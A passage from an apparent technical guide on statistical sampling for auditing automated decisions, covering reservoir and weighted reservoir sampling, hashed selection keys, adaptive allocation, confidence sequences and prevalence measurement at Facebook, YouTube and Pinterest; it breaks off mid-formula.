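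Selecting cases at the end of the month is simpler, but evidence can disappear before then. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system that chose which news stories to feature on the MSN homepage. It based those choices on reading histories that separate programs kept updating, so a history looked up later might differ from the one the system had used. Similarly, a reviewer who opens a benefit claim a month late may find that the address or income has changed.

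Waiting also means that a wrong payment has already gone out by the time a reviewer sees the case. A reviewer who sees it earlier can correct the decision before it does harm. The audit should then record the system's original decision, not the corrected one. Otherwise the estimate will describe a system in which reviewers check every decision, when in the running example they check only one in 500.

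### Independent draws and hashed case numbers

Poisson sampling needs no list of decisions in advance, because a computer can make a separate random draw for each decision as it arrives. When every decision has the same chance of selection, statisticians call this Bernoulli sampling.

Selecting cases with unequal chances is slightly harder, because the square-root rule divides by a sum over the whole month. The auditor can use last month's sum as a forecast. If the forecast is 10% too low, reviewers get about 2,220 cases instead of 2,000, but the estimate remains unbiased because the auditor still knows the chance each decision had of being selected.

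A keyed hash, a function that turns a case number and a secret key into a number that looks random but is the same every time, can replace the random number. A case is selected if its result is below its chance of review, so a result of 0.0013 selects a case with a 0.002 chance. Anyone who later obtains the key can confirm the selection. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) recommends a similar method for election audits. Colorado starts its random numbers from 20 rolls of a ten-sided die at a public ceremony, so people can check the sample afterwards but cannot predict it.

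*Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) advises election auditors to roll the dice only after officials have published the results, so that nobody can hide manipulation among ballots they know won't be reviewed. An audit that selects cases immediately cannot follow this advice, because the key has to exist before the decisions do. An insider with the key could give doubtful decisions case numbers that won't be selected. The auditor should therefore hold the key instead of the organisation, and should apply it only after each decision is on record.

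One way around the problem is to sample in small batches. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a protocol in which the data owner registers a fingerprint of every item with several independent servers. A public source emits a new random number every three seconds, and one generated after registration determines the sample. Preparing 100,000 items takes about a fifth of a second. An organisation making a million decisions a month could register each hour's decisions, about 1,400, and have its sample within seconds.

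The protocol also has to stop the owner from drawing several samples and showing only the most favorable one. Suppose 10 of 1,000 items are bad and the audit inspects 100. The audit misses all ten 35% of the time with a single draw, but 88% of the time if the owner can secretly choose among five draws. Karamuk and colleagues therefore have the servers refuse a second registration under the same agreed name.

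### A fixed number of cases from an unknown total

Vitter, in *Random Sampling with a Reservoir* (1985), studied how to draw a fixed number of records in one pass through a file of unknown length, such as a magnetic tape. The basic method, which he credits to Alan Waterman, keeps a provisional sample called a reservoir. For a sample of 2,000, it works as follows:

1. Put the first 2,000 decisions in the reservoir.
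2. When decision number $t$ arrives, admit it with probability $2{,}000/t$.
3. If it gets in, remove one of the existing 2,000 at random to make room.

The 4,000th decision has a one in two chance of getting in, while the millionth has only one in 500. But the 4,000th then has to survive many later arrivals. With a reservoir of $n$, arrival number $s$ displaces any particular case with probability $(n/s)\times(1/n)=1/s$. The chance that decision $t$ gets in and stays to the end is therefore

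$$\frac{n}{t}\times\frac{t}{t+1}\times\frac{t+1}{t+2}\times\cdots\times\frac{N-1}{N}=\frac{n}{N},$$

which is the same for every decision. The auditor can stop at any point and have an equal-chance sample of everything so far.

The disadvantage is that any case in the reservoir can be replaced until the stream stops. On average, about $n\,(1+\ln(N/n))$ decisions enter the reservoir at some point, or 14,400 in the running example. If reviewers started work on each case as it entered, six in seven of their reviews would be of cases that later dropped out. Vitter proves that no one-pass method can admit fewer on average if it must draw a fixed-size sample from an unknown total. A reservoir is therefore better for preserving evidence than for catching errors early. The system can copy the full record of each case on entry and delete the copy if the case drops out.

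### Reservoirs that favour risky cases

Efraimidis and Spirakis extended the reservoir to unequal chances in 2006. Each decision gets a selection weight $w$, such as the square root of its risk score. This is not the design weight, which is larger for cases that are less likely to enter the sample. The computer draws a random number $u$ for each decision and calculates a key,

$$k=\frac{-\ln u}{w},$$

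and the reservoir keeps the cases with the smallest keys. Efraimidis (2010), in *Weighted Random Sampling over Data Streams*, writes the key as $u^{1/w}$ and keeps the largest, which selects the same cases. A high selection weight shrinks the key, so risky cases tend to stay.

Here is a sample of two from four decisions:

| Decision | Selection weight | Random number | Key | In the sample | Inclusion probability | Design weight |
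|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | no | | |
| Second | 1 | 0.9 | 0.105 | yes | 0.26 | 3.85 |
| Third | 4 | 0.3 | 0.301 | no | | |
| Fourth | 10 | 0.8 | 0.022 | yes | 0.95 | 1.05 |

The inclusion probabilities come from the third-smallest key, 0.301, which serves as a threshold. *Multi-Objective Weighted Sampling* (2015) explains why. Hold the random numbers of the other three decisions fixed and ask when the second decision would enter the sample. It enters if its key is below the second-smallest key among the others, which is 0.301. For any decision in a sample of $n$, this cut-off is the $(n+1)$th smallest key overall, $\tau$. The chance of a key below $\tau$ is

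$$P\!\left(\frac{-\ln u}{w}<\tau\right)=P\!\left(u>e^{-w\tau}\right)=1-e^{-w\tau}.$$

This is $1-e^{-0.301}=0.26$ for the second decision and $1-e^{-3.01}=0.95$ for the fourth. Dividing by these probabilities gives an unbiased estimate for any fixed set of random numbers for the other decisions, so the estimate is also unbiased overall. In this sample the design weights add up to 4.9, a reasonable estimate of the number of decisions, which is four.

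The auditor must save the extra key. *Sampling Sketches for Concave Sublinear Functions of Frequencies* (2019) instead uses the key of the last case in the reservoir as the threshold and leaves that case out of the estimate, which is equally valid. Still counting that case overstates totals. When chances of selection are small, the error is about 0.05% with 2,000 cases but about 50% in a stratum with three. Pinterest draws daily samples with a weighted reservoir and uses the last kept key as an approximation, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026).

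The probabilities 0.26 and 0.95 apply only to this draw, because different random numbers would give a different threshold. Over all possible draws, the four decisions enter the sample with chances of 0.19, 0.19, 0.70 and 0.92. These chances are not proportional to the selection weights, since the fourth decision has ten times the weight of the first but less than five times the chance. Exact proportionality would give the fourth a chance of 1.25, which is impossible. The method behaves like drawing one case in proportion to weight, removing it, and drawing again from the rest, so a heavy case can fill only one of the two places.

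In a large stream the discrepancy is tiny, because $1-e^{-w\tau}$ is close to $w\tau$ when $w\tau$ is small. With square-root weights in the running example, a high-band case has about a 1.5% chance of selection, within 1% of the exactly proportional value. *Priority sampling*, a closely related method, uses $u/w$ as the key and gives each case a conditional chance of $w\tau$, capped at one. *Simple Analysis of Priority Sampling* (2023) notes that it also fixes the number of cases selected, which independent draws do only on average.

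*Adaptive threshold sampling and unbiased estimation* (Ting, 2017) shows that, given the threshold, the formulas for independent draws still give unbiased estimates of a total and its variance. The auditor can therefore use the variance formula for Poisson sampling with $1-e^{-w\tau}$ in place of $\pi_i$. This avoids calculating exact inclusion probabilities over all possible draws, which is impractical for a large sample because they depend on every order in which the cases could have been drawn.

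### Keeping to the budget when volume surges

Suppose the first half of the month brings 500,000 decisions, as expected, but the second half brings 1.5 million. An independent draw at one in 500 would select about 4,000 cases, twice what reviewers can handle. Stopping after 2,000 cases would be worse than exceeding reviewers' capacity, because the last million decisions would have no chance of review. If the surge came from a new type of customer or a faulty update, the auditor would most need to see those decisions.

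The auditor can instead lower the chance of selection to one in 1,500 for the second half. Each half then yields about 1,000 reviews, with design weights of 500 and 1,500. If both halves have an error rate of 0.65%, the standard error is about 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.18 for 2,000 reviews spread evenly over all two million decisions. In practice the auditor would adjust the chance daily, using the previous day's volume.

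If too many cases are waiting, the auditor can keep each one with a known probability and multiply that by the original probability to get its overall chance of selection. Keeping a third of the cases drawn at one in 500 gives one in 1,500. With a hash, this only requires a lower cut-off. The auditor cannot raise the chance of selection for decisions that have already gone by. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState*, a specification from an open-source project for monitoring software, likewise lets later stages reduce a record's sampling probability but never increase it.

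As a practical compromise between early and late selection, the system could save the complete evidence for one decision in 50, about 20,000 a month, and the auditor could later choose one in ten of those for review. Storage costs little compared with reviewers' time, and the auditor can base the final choice on the month's actual volume.

*Stream Sampling with Immediate Decision* (Panahbehagh, Jauslin and Tillé, 2021) presents a method for deciding immediately whether to select each case while closely controlling the sample size. The method keeps a running total of the inclusion probabilities and selects one case each time the total grows by one. If every case has a probability of 1/500, it selects one case from each block of 500. Until a case in the block is selected, the chance of selection rises from 1/500 for the first case to 1/499 for the second, and reaches certainty for the last.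 Each case still has an overall chance of 1/500.

That regularity lets anyone who knows the method infer, once reviewers pull a case, that the rest of the block won't be reviewed. It also leaves no unbiased estimate of the variance, as with taking every 500th decision from a list. A surge in decisions still brings more blocks, so the auditor still has to lower each case's chance of selection.

### Separate samples for each day or week

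With a month-long reservoir, reviewers must wait until the end of the month for a final list, but 30 daily reservoirs of 67 cases each give them one every morning. Each day becomes a stratum and gets the same number of reviews even when volume surges. Hourly strata are harder to fill. A 30-day month has 720 hours, so 2,000 reviews would allow fewer than three per hour, and dividing those among risk bands would leave many strata without any reviews.

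Audits of American unemployment insurance treat each week as a stratum. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *UI Benefit Accuracy Measurement Fact Sheet*, states draw random samples from each week's payments and denials, with each batch starting at midnight on Sunday. The department supplies a separate random starting number for each draw. A state with a yearly allocation of 480 paid claims normally reviews nine a week and should not go below six. The U.S. Department of Labor's *ET Handbook No. 395, 5th Edition* (2013) lets supervisors change the weekly number to fit staff holidays, as long as the yearly total stays the same.

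This flexibility does not bias the estimated error rate as long as each review is weighted by the number of payments it stands for. Suppose a state reviews nine of 9,000 payments in a quiet week and nine of 36,000 in a busy one. Each review stands for 1,000 payments in the first week and 4,000 in the second. If the error rate was 5% in the quiet week and 15% in the busy one, the rate for the two weeks together is 13%, but an unweighted average would give 10%.

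### When the model changes during the month

A new version of the model may produce scores on a different scale. This does not bias the estimate as long as each decision keeps the chance of selection it had under the version in use at the time, but it can waste reviews. If an update halfway through the month multiplies every score by four, square-root weights double, and a month-long weighted reservoir takes two thirds of its cases from the second half. In the running example, that would raise the standard error from 0.135 to about 0.143 points. Starting a new reservoir with each version avoids the problem.

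The auditor can also change the sampling plan in response to errors reviewers have already found, but such plans need their own estimation methods.

### Several decisions about one person

One person may apply three times in a month, or one application may lead to separate decisions on identity, income and payment. Reviewers often need to see related decisions together. Separate random draws rarely select all of them, but a hash of the person's number gives every decision about that person the same random value.

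OpenTelemetry uses a shared random value in this way to follow a request through several computer services. In its example, one service keeps every record, another keeps one in ten and a third keeps one in 1,000. One request in 1,000 then has a complete set of records, compared with one in 10,000 if each service made a separate draw.

If the auditor reviews all of a person's decisions whenever any one of them is selected, the decisions' inclusion probabilities change. Suppose a person has three decisions with selection probabilities of 2%, 1% and 1%. If the decisions share one random value, all three enter the sample exactly when that value is below 2%, so each has an inclusion probability of 2%. With separate draws, the probability that at least one is selected is $1-0.98\times0.99\times0.99$, or about 4%. Using the original 1% for the two safer decisions would give them twice the correct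 weight with a shared value and about four times the correct weight with separate draws. The auditor can calculate the right probability only at the end of the period, since the person may still submit another application.

Reviewing by person also reduces precision when mistakes repeat. In the extreme case where each person has five decisions that are either all right or all wrong, 2,000 reviews selected with equal chance cover 400 people and are only as informative as 400 separate decisions. The standard error is then 0.40 points instead of 0.18. The auditor should change the key every month, because a permanent key with fixed chances would select the same people repeatedly and never reach the others.

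### Results that arrive late

Difficult cases take longer to review and are often the ones decided wrongly. Suppose that by the reporting date reviewers have finished 95% of the correct decisions in a sample of 2,000 but only 60% of the 13 wrong ones. The error rate among finished reviews is then about 0.41%, while the rate in the full sample is 0.65%. The deadline causes this bias, and the sampling weights cannot remove it.

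Agarwal and colleagues met a similar problem with clicks on news stories. Their system waits a fixed time after every choice (ten minutes at MSN) before using the result. In a test on recorded data, they let clicks on the two most popular stories arrive before the others. The system's predicted performance during training was then 1.3 times what it achieved on later data. With correct data, the two figures had always agreed to within 5%.

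An audit can give reviewers the same number of weeks after selection to finish each case, but it should not copy the system's practice of assuming a default result when none arrives. Counting unfinished reviews as correct would lower the estimated error rate further. The auditor can report the number of unfinished cases and calculate the error rate twice, first counting the decisions in those cases as correct and then counting them as wrong.

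### What to record at the moment of selection

To reproduce the estimate later, the auditor needs a record that nobody updates afterwards. For each selected case, it should contain:

- the case number, the time, and the stratum or batch;
- the system's original decision and a copy of the information it used;
- the risk score and the version of the model that produced it;
- the inclusion probability or, for a weighted reservoir, the selection weight and the key;
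- the random number, or the hash and a reference to the secret key;
- any later step that dropped cases at random, with its probability.

The auditor also needs the number of decisions in each stratum, the final threshold of each reservoir and, for a model-assisted estimate, the scores of the unselected decisions. Cases that reviewers opened because of a complaint need a separate label. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* keeps such cases out of the statistical sample unless the random draw also picks them.

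The probability in each record must be that of the decision recorded there. MSN's editors sometimes replaced the system's choice of story, and an ordinary log would pair the editors' choice with the probability of the system's choice. When Agarwal and colleagues simulated this by overriding 10% of the choices, predicted and tested performance differed by a factor of three. When they instead replaced the reading history in 20% of the records with default values, the two differed by a factor of 1.2. They were testing a system that learns from its log, but an audit also divides by the recorded probabilities.

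An organisation that did not save its selection probabilities may try to recalculate them from current scores. Suppose the running example used the square-root rule, which made high-band decisions ten times as likely to be selected as low-band ones. Since then, complaints have been added to the database, and the model has moved half the wrong decisions in the low and middle bands into the high band. The recalculated probabilities for those errors are too high, so their design weights are too small. The estimated error rate averages 0.49% instead of 0.65%.

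The bias can also go the other way. If someone has deleted the data field that made high-band cases look risky, half of them may now score as low-band. Each error in that half would count ten times as much as it should, and the estimate would average 1.55%.

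## Sampling plans that change as reviews come in, from 2010

If the first 500 reviews of the month show that one group of decisions goes wrong far more often than expected, the auditor may want to use the other 1,500 reviews on that group. A pilot allows only one such change, but in 2010 machine-learning researchers began to publish methods that use each batch of labels to decide where to sample next. They wanted to test classifiers on collections far too large to label in full.

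### Learning the allocation while labelling

*Online Stratified Sampling* (Bennett and Carvalho, 2010) describes work at Microsoft on estimating the precision of web classifiers, which is the share of pages placed in a category that belong there. Their method needed about 20% fewer labels on average to reach the same confidence interval.

In the method patented in *Online stratified sampling for classifier evaluation* (Bennett and Carvalho, 2013), a computer sorts the items into bins by classifier score and gives each bin a starting estimate. It uses these estimates to draw a batch by Neyman allocation. After people label the batch, the computer updates the estimates and draws another, stopping once the standard error has met its target twice in a row.

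The patent also divides each bin's share by the square root of its cost, and suggests assigning a higher cost to bins with fewer positive cases. This adjustment is unsuitable for an auditor counting rare errors. If a bin with error rate $p$ has a cost of $1/p$, its share becomes roughly $N\sqrt{p}\times\sqrt{p}=Np$. The auditor would then be sampling in proportion to risk, which estimates the error rate no better than giving every decision an equal chance of selection.

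In *Active Evaluation of Classifiers on Large Datasets*, Katariya, Iyer and Sarawagi also used the labels to redraw the strata, to group items on which the classifier is about equally accurate.

Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010), in *Active Risk Estimation*, gave every item its own chance of selection. Let $e_i$ be the model's own estimate of the chance that it is wrong about item $i$, and $R$ the average of the $e_i$. They divide by the sum of the weights, so the variance depends on the residual $y_i-R$, and the best chance of selection is proportional to its root mean square:

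$$q_i \;\propto\; \sqrt{e_i(1-R)^2+(1-e_i)R^2}=\sqrt{(1-2R)\,e_i+R^2}.$$

In the running example this gives 1,339, 514 and 147 reviews, almost the same as the square-root rule. The $R^2$ term matters mainly for items to which the model assigns no chance of error, because it still gives them some chance of review.

Sawade and colleagues tested the rule on a spam filter. The filter was trained on emails received up to February 2008 and had an error rate of 2.45% on later ones. Seventy labels chosen by the rule gave about as accurate an estimate of that rate as 200 chosen uniformly. Uniform sampling did better with a naive Bayes model, a simple classifier, because the model was confidently wrong about several items and the rule rarely selected them.

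Their plan is fixed before anyone labels a case, so the labels cannot correct a model's wrong estimates of its own accuracy. Later methods make that correction. OASIS, which Marchant and Rubinstein published in 2017, tests software that decides whether two database records describe the same person or product, and updates the selection chances as labels arrive. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) extends this approach to other tests in which one outcome is very rare, and re-estimates the probability of every possible label after each batch. Researchers also call such methods active testing, the name Kossen and colleagues used for their method in 2021.

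### Why a plain average is biased

Suppose the true error rate in the low band is 0.2%, and the auditor reviews 500 decisions there, adding another 1,000 only if the first 500 contain an error. In 37% of months the first 500 contain no errors and the auditor reports zero. Over all months, the share of errors among the reviewed cases averages 0.15%, which implies about 1,360 wrong decisions in the band instead of 1,800. The estimate is too low on average because, as with a reused pilot, later reviews dilute only the high early results.

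The remedy is to weight each draw by its probability given everything that happened before it. Let $A_{t-1}$ be the decisions already reviewed before draw $t$. Using only those results, the auditor sets a chance $q_{i,t}$ for every remaining decision, then draws decision $I_t$ and calculates

$$Z_t=\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i\in A_{t-1}}y_i+\frac{y_{I_t}}{q_{I_t,t}}\right).$$

The first part counts the errors already found. The second estimates the number of errors among the remaining decisions, and its average given the past is $\sum q_{i,t}\,(y_i/q_{i,t})=\sum y_i$ over those decisions. So $Z_t$ averages to the true error rate whatever the earlier results were, and the mean of $Z_t$ over the draws is unbiased if the number of draws is fixed in advance.

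In an example with four decisions, A to D, A and C are wrong. Reviewers have checked A, and the auditor will draw B next with probability 1/2, or C or D with probability 1/4 each. $Z_t$ is 1/4 if the auditor draws B or D, and $(1+4)/4=5/4$ if the auditor draws C. The average is $0.75\times0.25+0.25\times1.25=0.5$, which is the true error rate.

Adaptive methods usually draw a share of the sample uniformly at random, so that every decision keeps some chance of selection even if early reviews find no errors. The auditor must also set the selection probabilities before seeing which case is drawn, and must not redraw because a case looks unpromising.

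### Stopping when the interval looks good

An auditor who watches results arrive will be tempted to stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough. Suppose the auditor in the running example gives every decision an equal chance of selection, calculates the usual 95% interval after every 100 reviews, and stops once the ends of the interval are within 0.3 points of the estimate at two checks in a row. In 27% of months, the first 200 reviews contain no errors, so both intervals have zero width and the audit ends with a reported error rate of zero. The starting estimates in Bennett and Carvalho's patent guard against this failure, but stopping after two narrow intervals in a row gives no general guarantee.

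Even when the usual interval works well at a fixed sample size, it becomes less reliable if the auditor calculates it repeatedly as reviews come in. If estimates follow a normal distribution and the auditor calculates a 95% interval after each of ten equal batches, there is about a 19% chance that at least one interval excludes the true value. If an auditor wants to show that the error rate is below 1% and stops at the first interval wholly below 1%, a system with a true rate of exactly 1% passes about 10% of the time, instead of 2.5% with a single calculation.

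### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2,\dots$, one after each review, that satisfies

$$P(\text{for some } t,\ p\notin C_t)\le\delta .$$

With $\delta=5\%$, there is at least a 95% chance that every interval in the series contains the true rate. The auditor can therefore check the interval after each review and stop sampling for any reason.

One way to build such a series is to imagine a gambler for every possible error rate $m$. Each starts with £1 and bets against the claim that the true rate is $m$. After $t$ reviews the gambler's wealth is

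$$W_t(m)=\prod_{s=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda_s\,(Z_s-m)\bigr),$$

where the gambler chooses the stake $\lambda_s$ before seeing $Z_s$ and keeps it small enough that wealth can't fall below zero. If $m$ is the true rate, each factor averages one and the game is fair. The chance that wealth ever reaches £40 is then at most one in 40, because otherwise a gambler who quit at £40 would average more than £1. This is Ville's inequality, from 1939. With one gambler betting that the rate is higher than $m$ and another that it is lower, the combined chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. The interval contains every $m$ against which neither gambler has yet reached £40.

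To test the claim that 2% of decisions are wrong, a gambler starts with £1 and bets that the rate is lower. If every decision is equally likely to be sampled, a stake of 0.5 multiplies the money by 1.01 for each correct decision and by 0.51 for each wrong one. A run of 371 correct decisions brings the money to £40, which rules out 2%. Each error adds about 68 to the number of correct decisions needed. Doubling the stake would reduce the required run to 187, but a single error would then lose 98% of the money.

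When the true rate is 0.65%, an auditor using the stake of 0.5 can typically rule out a rate of 2% after about 670 reviews. Ruling out 1% takes about 5,200 reviews even with the best constant stake, whereas the upper end of the usual interval falls to 1% after about 2,000. Being able to check the results at any time requires many more reviews when the true rate is close to the limit.

### Stopping a financial audit early

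*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, by Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, uses confidence sequences to estimate the misstated share of a total amount of money. The audit continues until the interval for that share is no wider than a chosen $\varepsilon$, and the interval must contain the true share with probability at least $1-\delta$. The term "risk-limiting" comes from election audits, which test an announced result instead of estimating an amount.

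In the basic plan, each draw picks one of the remaining transactions with a chance proportional to its book value. Let $F$ be the misstated share found so far and $U$ the share of the money not yet reviewed. If the selected transaction has a tainting of $f$, the new observation is simply

$$Z_t=F+U f .$$

It always lies between $F$ and $F+U$, so the gamblers can place large bets. If no transaction is misstated by more than its book value, the true share must also lie in this range. Intersecting the confidence sequence with the range narrows the sequence quickly once reviewers have checked the few largest transactions.

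Shekhar and colleagues also consider selecting each item with probability proportional to its book value times its predicted tainting. They recommend this plan only when the predictions are known to be within a fixed percentage of the truth. Otherwise they sample in proportion to book value and use the predictions to correct the estimate, giving the correction less weight if the predictions turn out to be unrelated to the results.

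In their simulations, sampling by book value gave narrower intervals than uniform sampling in all four settings. The gains were largest when a few transactions accounted for most of the money. They repeated the test on house sales in King County, Washington, using sale prices as book values and inventing the errors. Sampling by price again needed far fewer reviews than uniform sampling, and correction helped more as the predictions improved. The evidence is limited because the reported runs used only 200 to 250 transactions and none of the errors came from a real audit.

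### ATLAS

*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) presents ATLAS, a method that combines an adaptive Neyman allocation with a confidence sequence. Its main case is a scheme in Kenya that pays landowners for wildlife recorded on their land. People or software label the species in each camera record, and experts can check only some of the labels.

Before each review, ATLAS predicts the error rate $\hat e_g$ in every stratum $g$ from the reviews so far. If $M_g$ records remain there, the chance that the next review comes from that stratum is

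$$0.3\,\frac{M_g}{\sum_k M_k}+0.7\,\frac{M_g\sqrt{\hat e_g(1-\hat e_g)}}{\sum_k M_k\sqrt{\hat e_k(1-\hat e_k)}} .$$

It picks a record at random within the stratum, then uses the prediction to correct the estimate, as the difference estimator does.

Lin and colleagues replayed audits of four datasets with already checked labels: the Kenyan records, two sets of images and a set of words from news articles. The table shows the median number of reviews needed, over 100 runs, to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points at 95.5% confidence.

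| Dataset | Records | ATLAS | ATLAS with uniform draws | Chances proportional to predicted risk | Usual interval, size fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan wildlife | 33,403 | 603 | 814 | over 5,000 | 1,481 |
| CIFAR-10N (images) | 50,000 | 790 | 980 | over 5,000 | 1,434 |
| ReImageNet (images) | 30,908 | 1,394 | 1,539 | 1,671 | 748 |
| CleanCoNLL (words) | 301,353 | 281 | 293 | 1,575 | 119 |

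Choosing cases adaptively took 4% to 26% fewer reviews than drawing them uniformly. The reduction was smallest for the words, only 1.2% of which had wrong labels. A margin of two points is also too wide for errors that rare, so the test provides little evidence about a system with an error rate of 0.65%.

The fifth column applies Shekhar and colleagues' plan for accurate predictions to yes-or-no errors. The plan is unsuitable for them because an error in a record with a low predicted risk gets a very large weight. With uniform draws and corrected estimates, the same group's software needed 2,016 reviews for the Kenyan data.

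ATLAS seems to need fewer reviews than even the fixed-size interval on the first two datasets, but that interval made no use of predictions. Lin and colleagues also ran ATLAS on the Kenyan data with the same 50% prediction for every stratum, which removes the benefit of both correction and adaptive selection. It then needed about 2,450 reviews, 65% more than the fixed-size interval, which is roughly the increase required to be able to stop at any time. With predictions learned during the audit, uniform draws needed only 814. Most of the improvement on these data therefore came from correcting the estimate, and choosing cases adaptively reduced the total by another 211 reviews.

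Adaptive selection reduced the number of reviews more when only some records affected the result. One test estimated an accuracy score for labels of human-made objects in a dataset that also contained animals and other things. ATLAS needed a median of 2,250 reviews, compared with 7,638 for uniform sampling. An audit of the share of eligible people who were refused is similar, because correct refusals of ineligible people do not affect that share.

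### When early results mislead

Lin and colleagues also tested ATLAS with deliberately distorted predictions. When the predictions were strongly overconfident, ATLAS needed 1,260 reviews for the Kenyan data, 43% more than uniform draws with the same predictions. Reversing the ranking of uncertain and predictable strata for only the first 100 reviews left ATLAS 17% slower than uniform draws, even though it used the normal predictions afterward. With the ranking reversed throughout, 35 of 100 runs failed to reach the target within 5,000 reviews.

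The intervals for the Kenyan error rate contained the true value at every look in 94 of 100 normal runs, close to the guaranteed 95.5%. For an accuracy score on the news data, the intervals from the version with uniform draws did so in only 89 of 100, which would be unusual if the guarantee held exactly.

A variant that relies on a Bayesian model, without the guarantee of a confidence sequence, needed only 250 reviews to estimate the diversity of species in the Kenyan data to within 5%, compared with 1,625 for the version with the guarantee. Its intervals contained the true value at the moment of stopping in 96 of 100 runs, but at every look in only 71. An auditor who stopped for some other reason therefore could not count on the stated confidence.

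### Adapting first, then fixing the plan

An auditor can also adapt the sampling plan only during a first stage. *Finite-sample certification of coverage regret for budgeted document selection* (Serdyukova, 2026) uses this design to check a choice of documents for an AI system that looks up material before answering questions. It certifies an upper limit on how much worse the chosen documents cover users' questions than the best set within the budget would.

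An auditor may use a pilot to choose the documents, decide which alternatives to compare and set the labelling rate in each stratum. The rates then stay fixed while an independent audit collects new labels, so the pilot's results cannot bias the audit's averages. Selecting by some further feature within a stratum would remove this protection unless the auditor recorded and used the resulting selection probabilities.

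The certificates held in all 2,000 simulated audits, but they were very loose. The true loss was about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the smallest certificate averaged 0.293 with 100 labelled questions in each of three strata and 0.033 with 1,600 in each. One reason is that the certificate must hold for 4,525 alternative selections at once. Another is that Serdyukova has to estimate the size of each stratum, which accounts for about 0.012 of the 0.033. An auditor of past decisions can count the decisions in each stratum and so avoid this second source of looseness.

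### Is adapting worth the trouble?

In the running example, proportional sampling gives a standard error of 0.173 points. Learning the error rates during a first audit could at best cut that to 0.133. An auditor with rough guesses from earlier months already reaches 0.138, so adapting within the month could save at most about 7% of the reviews, and a few misleading early results could cancel that saving.

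*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends stratified sampling to online platforms partly because even an unfair classifier cannot bias the estimate. A fixed stratified plan is much easier to check than an adaptive one, because an outsider needs only the stratum sizes, the number of reviews in each and the random numbers. To check an adaptive plan, the outsider must replay every draw in order, using the predictions and verdicts as they stood at the time. If a second reader later overturns an early verdict, the auditor should correct the result but keep the original selection probabilities, because they were used for the draws.

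Adapting the sampling plan also requires quick verdicts. If a benefit review takes several weeks, most of the month's cases will have been assigned to reviewers before the first results come back. Shekhar and colleagues allow for batches, but with only two or three batches a month, the method differs little from a pilot.

For a regular monthly audit, the simplest arrangement is to fix the plan and sample size at the start of each month and revise them between months. Adapting within the month is more useful for a new system with no review history, or after an update that makes the old results unreliable. If the auditor may stop early, the interval should come from a confidence sequence, even if the plan is not adaptive.

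## Daily measurement on content platforms, from 2017

Some social media companies measure rule-breaking content every day. Their main measure is prevalence, the share of views in a period that went to content breaking a given rule. If post $j$ had $C_j$ views, and $Y_j$ is 1 when the post breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, the prevalence is

$$\theta=\frac{\sum_j C_j Y_j}{\sum_j C_j}.$$

This measure resembles an impact-weighted error rate in which each error is weighted by its views. It counts views of posts that Facebook's systems never detected, posts that they wrongly left up, and posts that they removed only after people had seen them (Facebook, 2019). It does not count wrongful removals. A post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one. Meta, Facebook's parent company, put the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20–0.21%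 in the second quarter of 2026.

### Facebook's early sampling code

Facebook engineers developed the open-source code *ml_sampler* from 2017 and archived it in 2021. It uses a model's scores to find more of the rare items in a large population, then reweights the sample to estimate how common they are. In its demonstration, sampling in proportion to the score found the most violations. It also gave the narrowest error bars when the model was good, but the variance grew when the model was worse. Sampling roughly evenly across the range of scores found fewer violations but was the best compromise across models of different quality.

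Score-based sampling may perform better in the example code than on real data. About half of the code's million records have the minimum score of 0.001, while the average score is about 4. Under the formula that generates the labels, those low-scoring records have practically no chance of being violations, so neglecting them does no harm.

### YouTube's five strata

*Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes sampling at YouTube and derives the square-root rule with views as the stake. A classifier's raw score is usually a poor substitute for the probability used in the rule, because engineers often train classifiers on data with extra violations. Liu therefore suggests using past reviews to estimate how often videos with each score break YouTube's guidelines. To guard against mistakes, Liu also suggests Hesterberg's mixture, which draws a share of the sample by views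 alone.

By 2021 YouTube had a stratified design, which *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) assessed for Google. Four strata covered different ranges of scores, and a fifth held videos without a score, such as very recent uploads. Reviewers checked about 4,000 views a day, and YouTube revised the allocation daily using results from the previous 90 days. Barnett suggested considering a shorter period, such as 30 days, because a 90-day average reacts slowly to changes in violation rates.

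Barnett tested the design on an invented population with a prevalence of 0.2%. The safest stratum held 80% of views and received 52% of the reviews. The standard error was 0.054 percentage points, compared with 0.071 if every view had an equal chance of selection. Equal-chance sampling would need about 1.7 times as many reviews to match the design's precision. Splitting the population into nine strata lowered the standard error only to 0.052.

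YouTube published a rate of 0.18% for the first quarter of 2021, with a margin of 0.01 percentage points. Averaging 91 days like the one in Barnett's example gives almost the same margin, so the published margin is plausible. Google paid for Barnett's assessment, which endorses the design but not the published rates, because Barnett had no access to the underlying data or code and did not evaluate the quality of the reviews.

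### Pinterest's weighted sample

Pinterest, a site where people save and share images, gives each post its own chance of selection. Dobi and colleagues describe a system that had run daily for over a year by early 2026. It gives post $j$, with $C_j$ views that day and a risk score $s_j$, the selection weight

$$w_j=C_j^{\nu}\,\bigl(s_j^{\gamma}+\varepsilon\bigr).$$

The exponent $\nu$ controls how much views affect the weight, and $\gamma$ controls how much the score does. The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the weight above zero. If both exponents are 0, every post has the same chance of selection. Setting $\nu=1$ and $\gamma=0$ samples by views alone, and setting both to 1 samples by views times score. A value of $\nu$ below 1 makes the most viewed posts less dominant. If the scores were true probabilities, $\nu=1$ and $\gamma=\tfrac12$ would give the square-root rule. Posts without a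 score receive a substitute, such as the day's median, so new content can still be selected.

A weighted reservoir then draws a fixed number of posts from the day's stream. With $p_i=w_i/\sum_j w_j$, the estimated prevalence is the ratio

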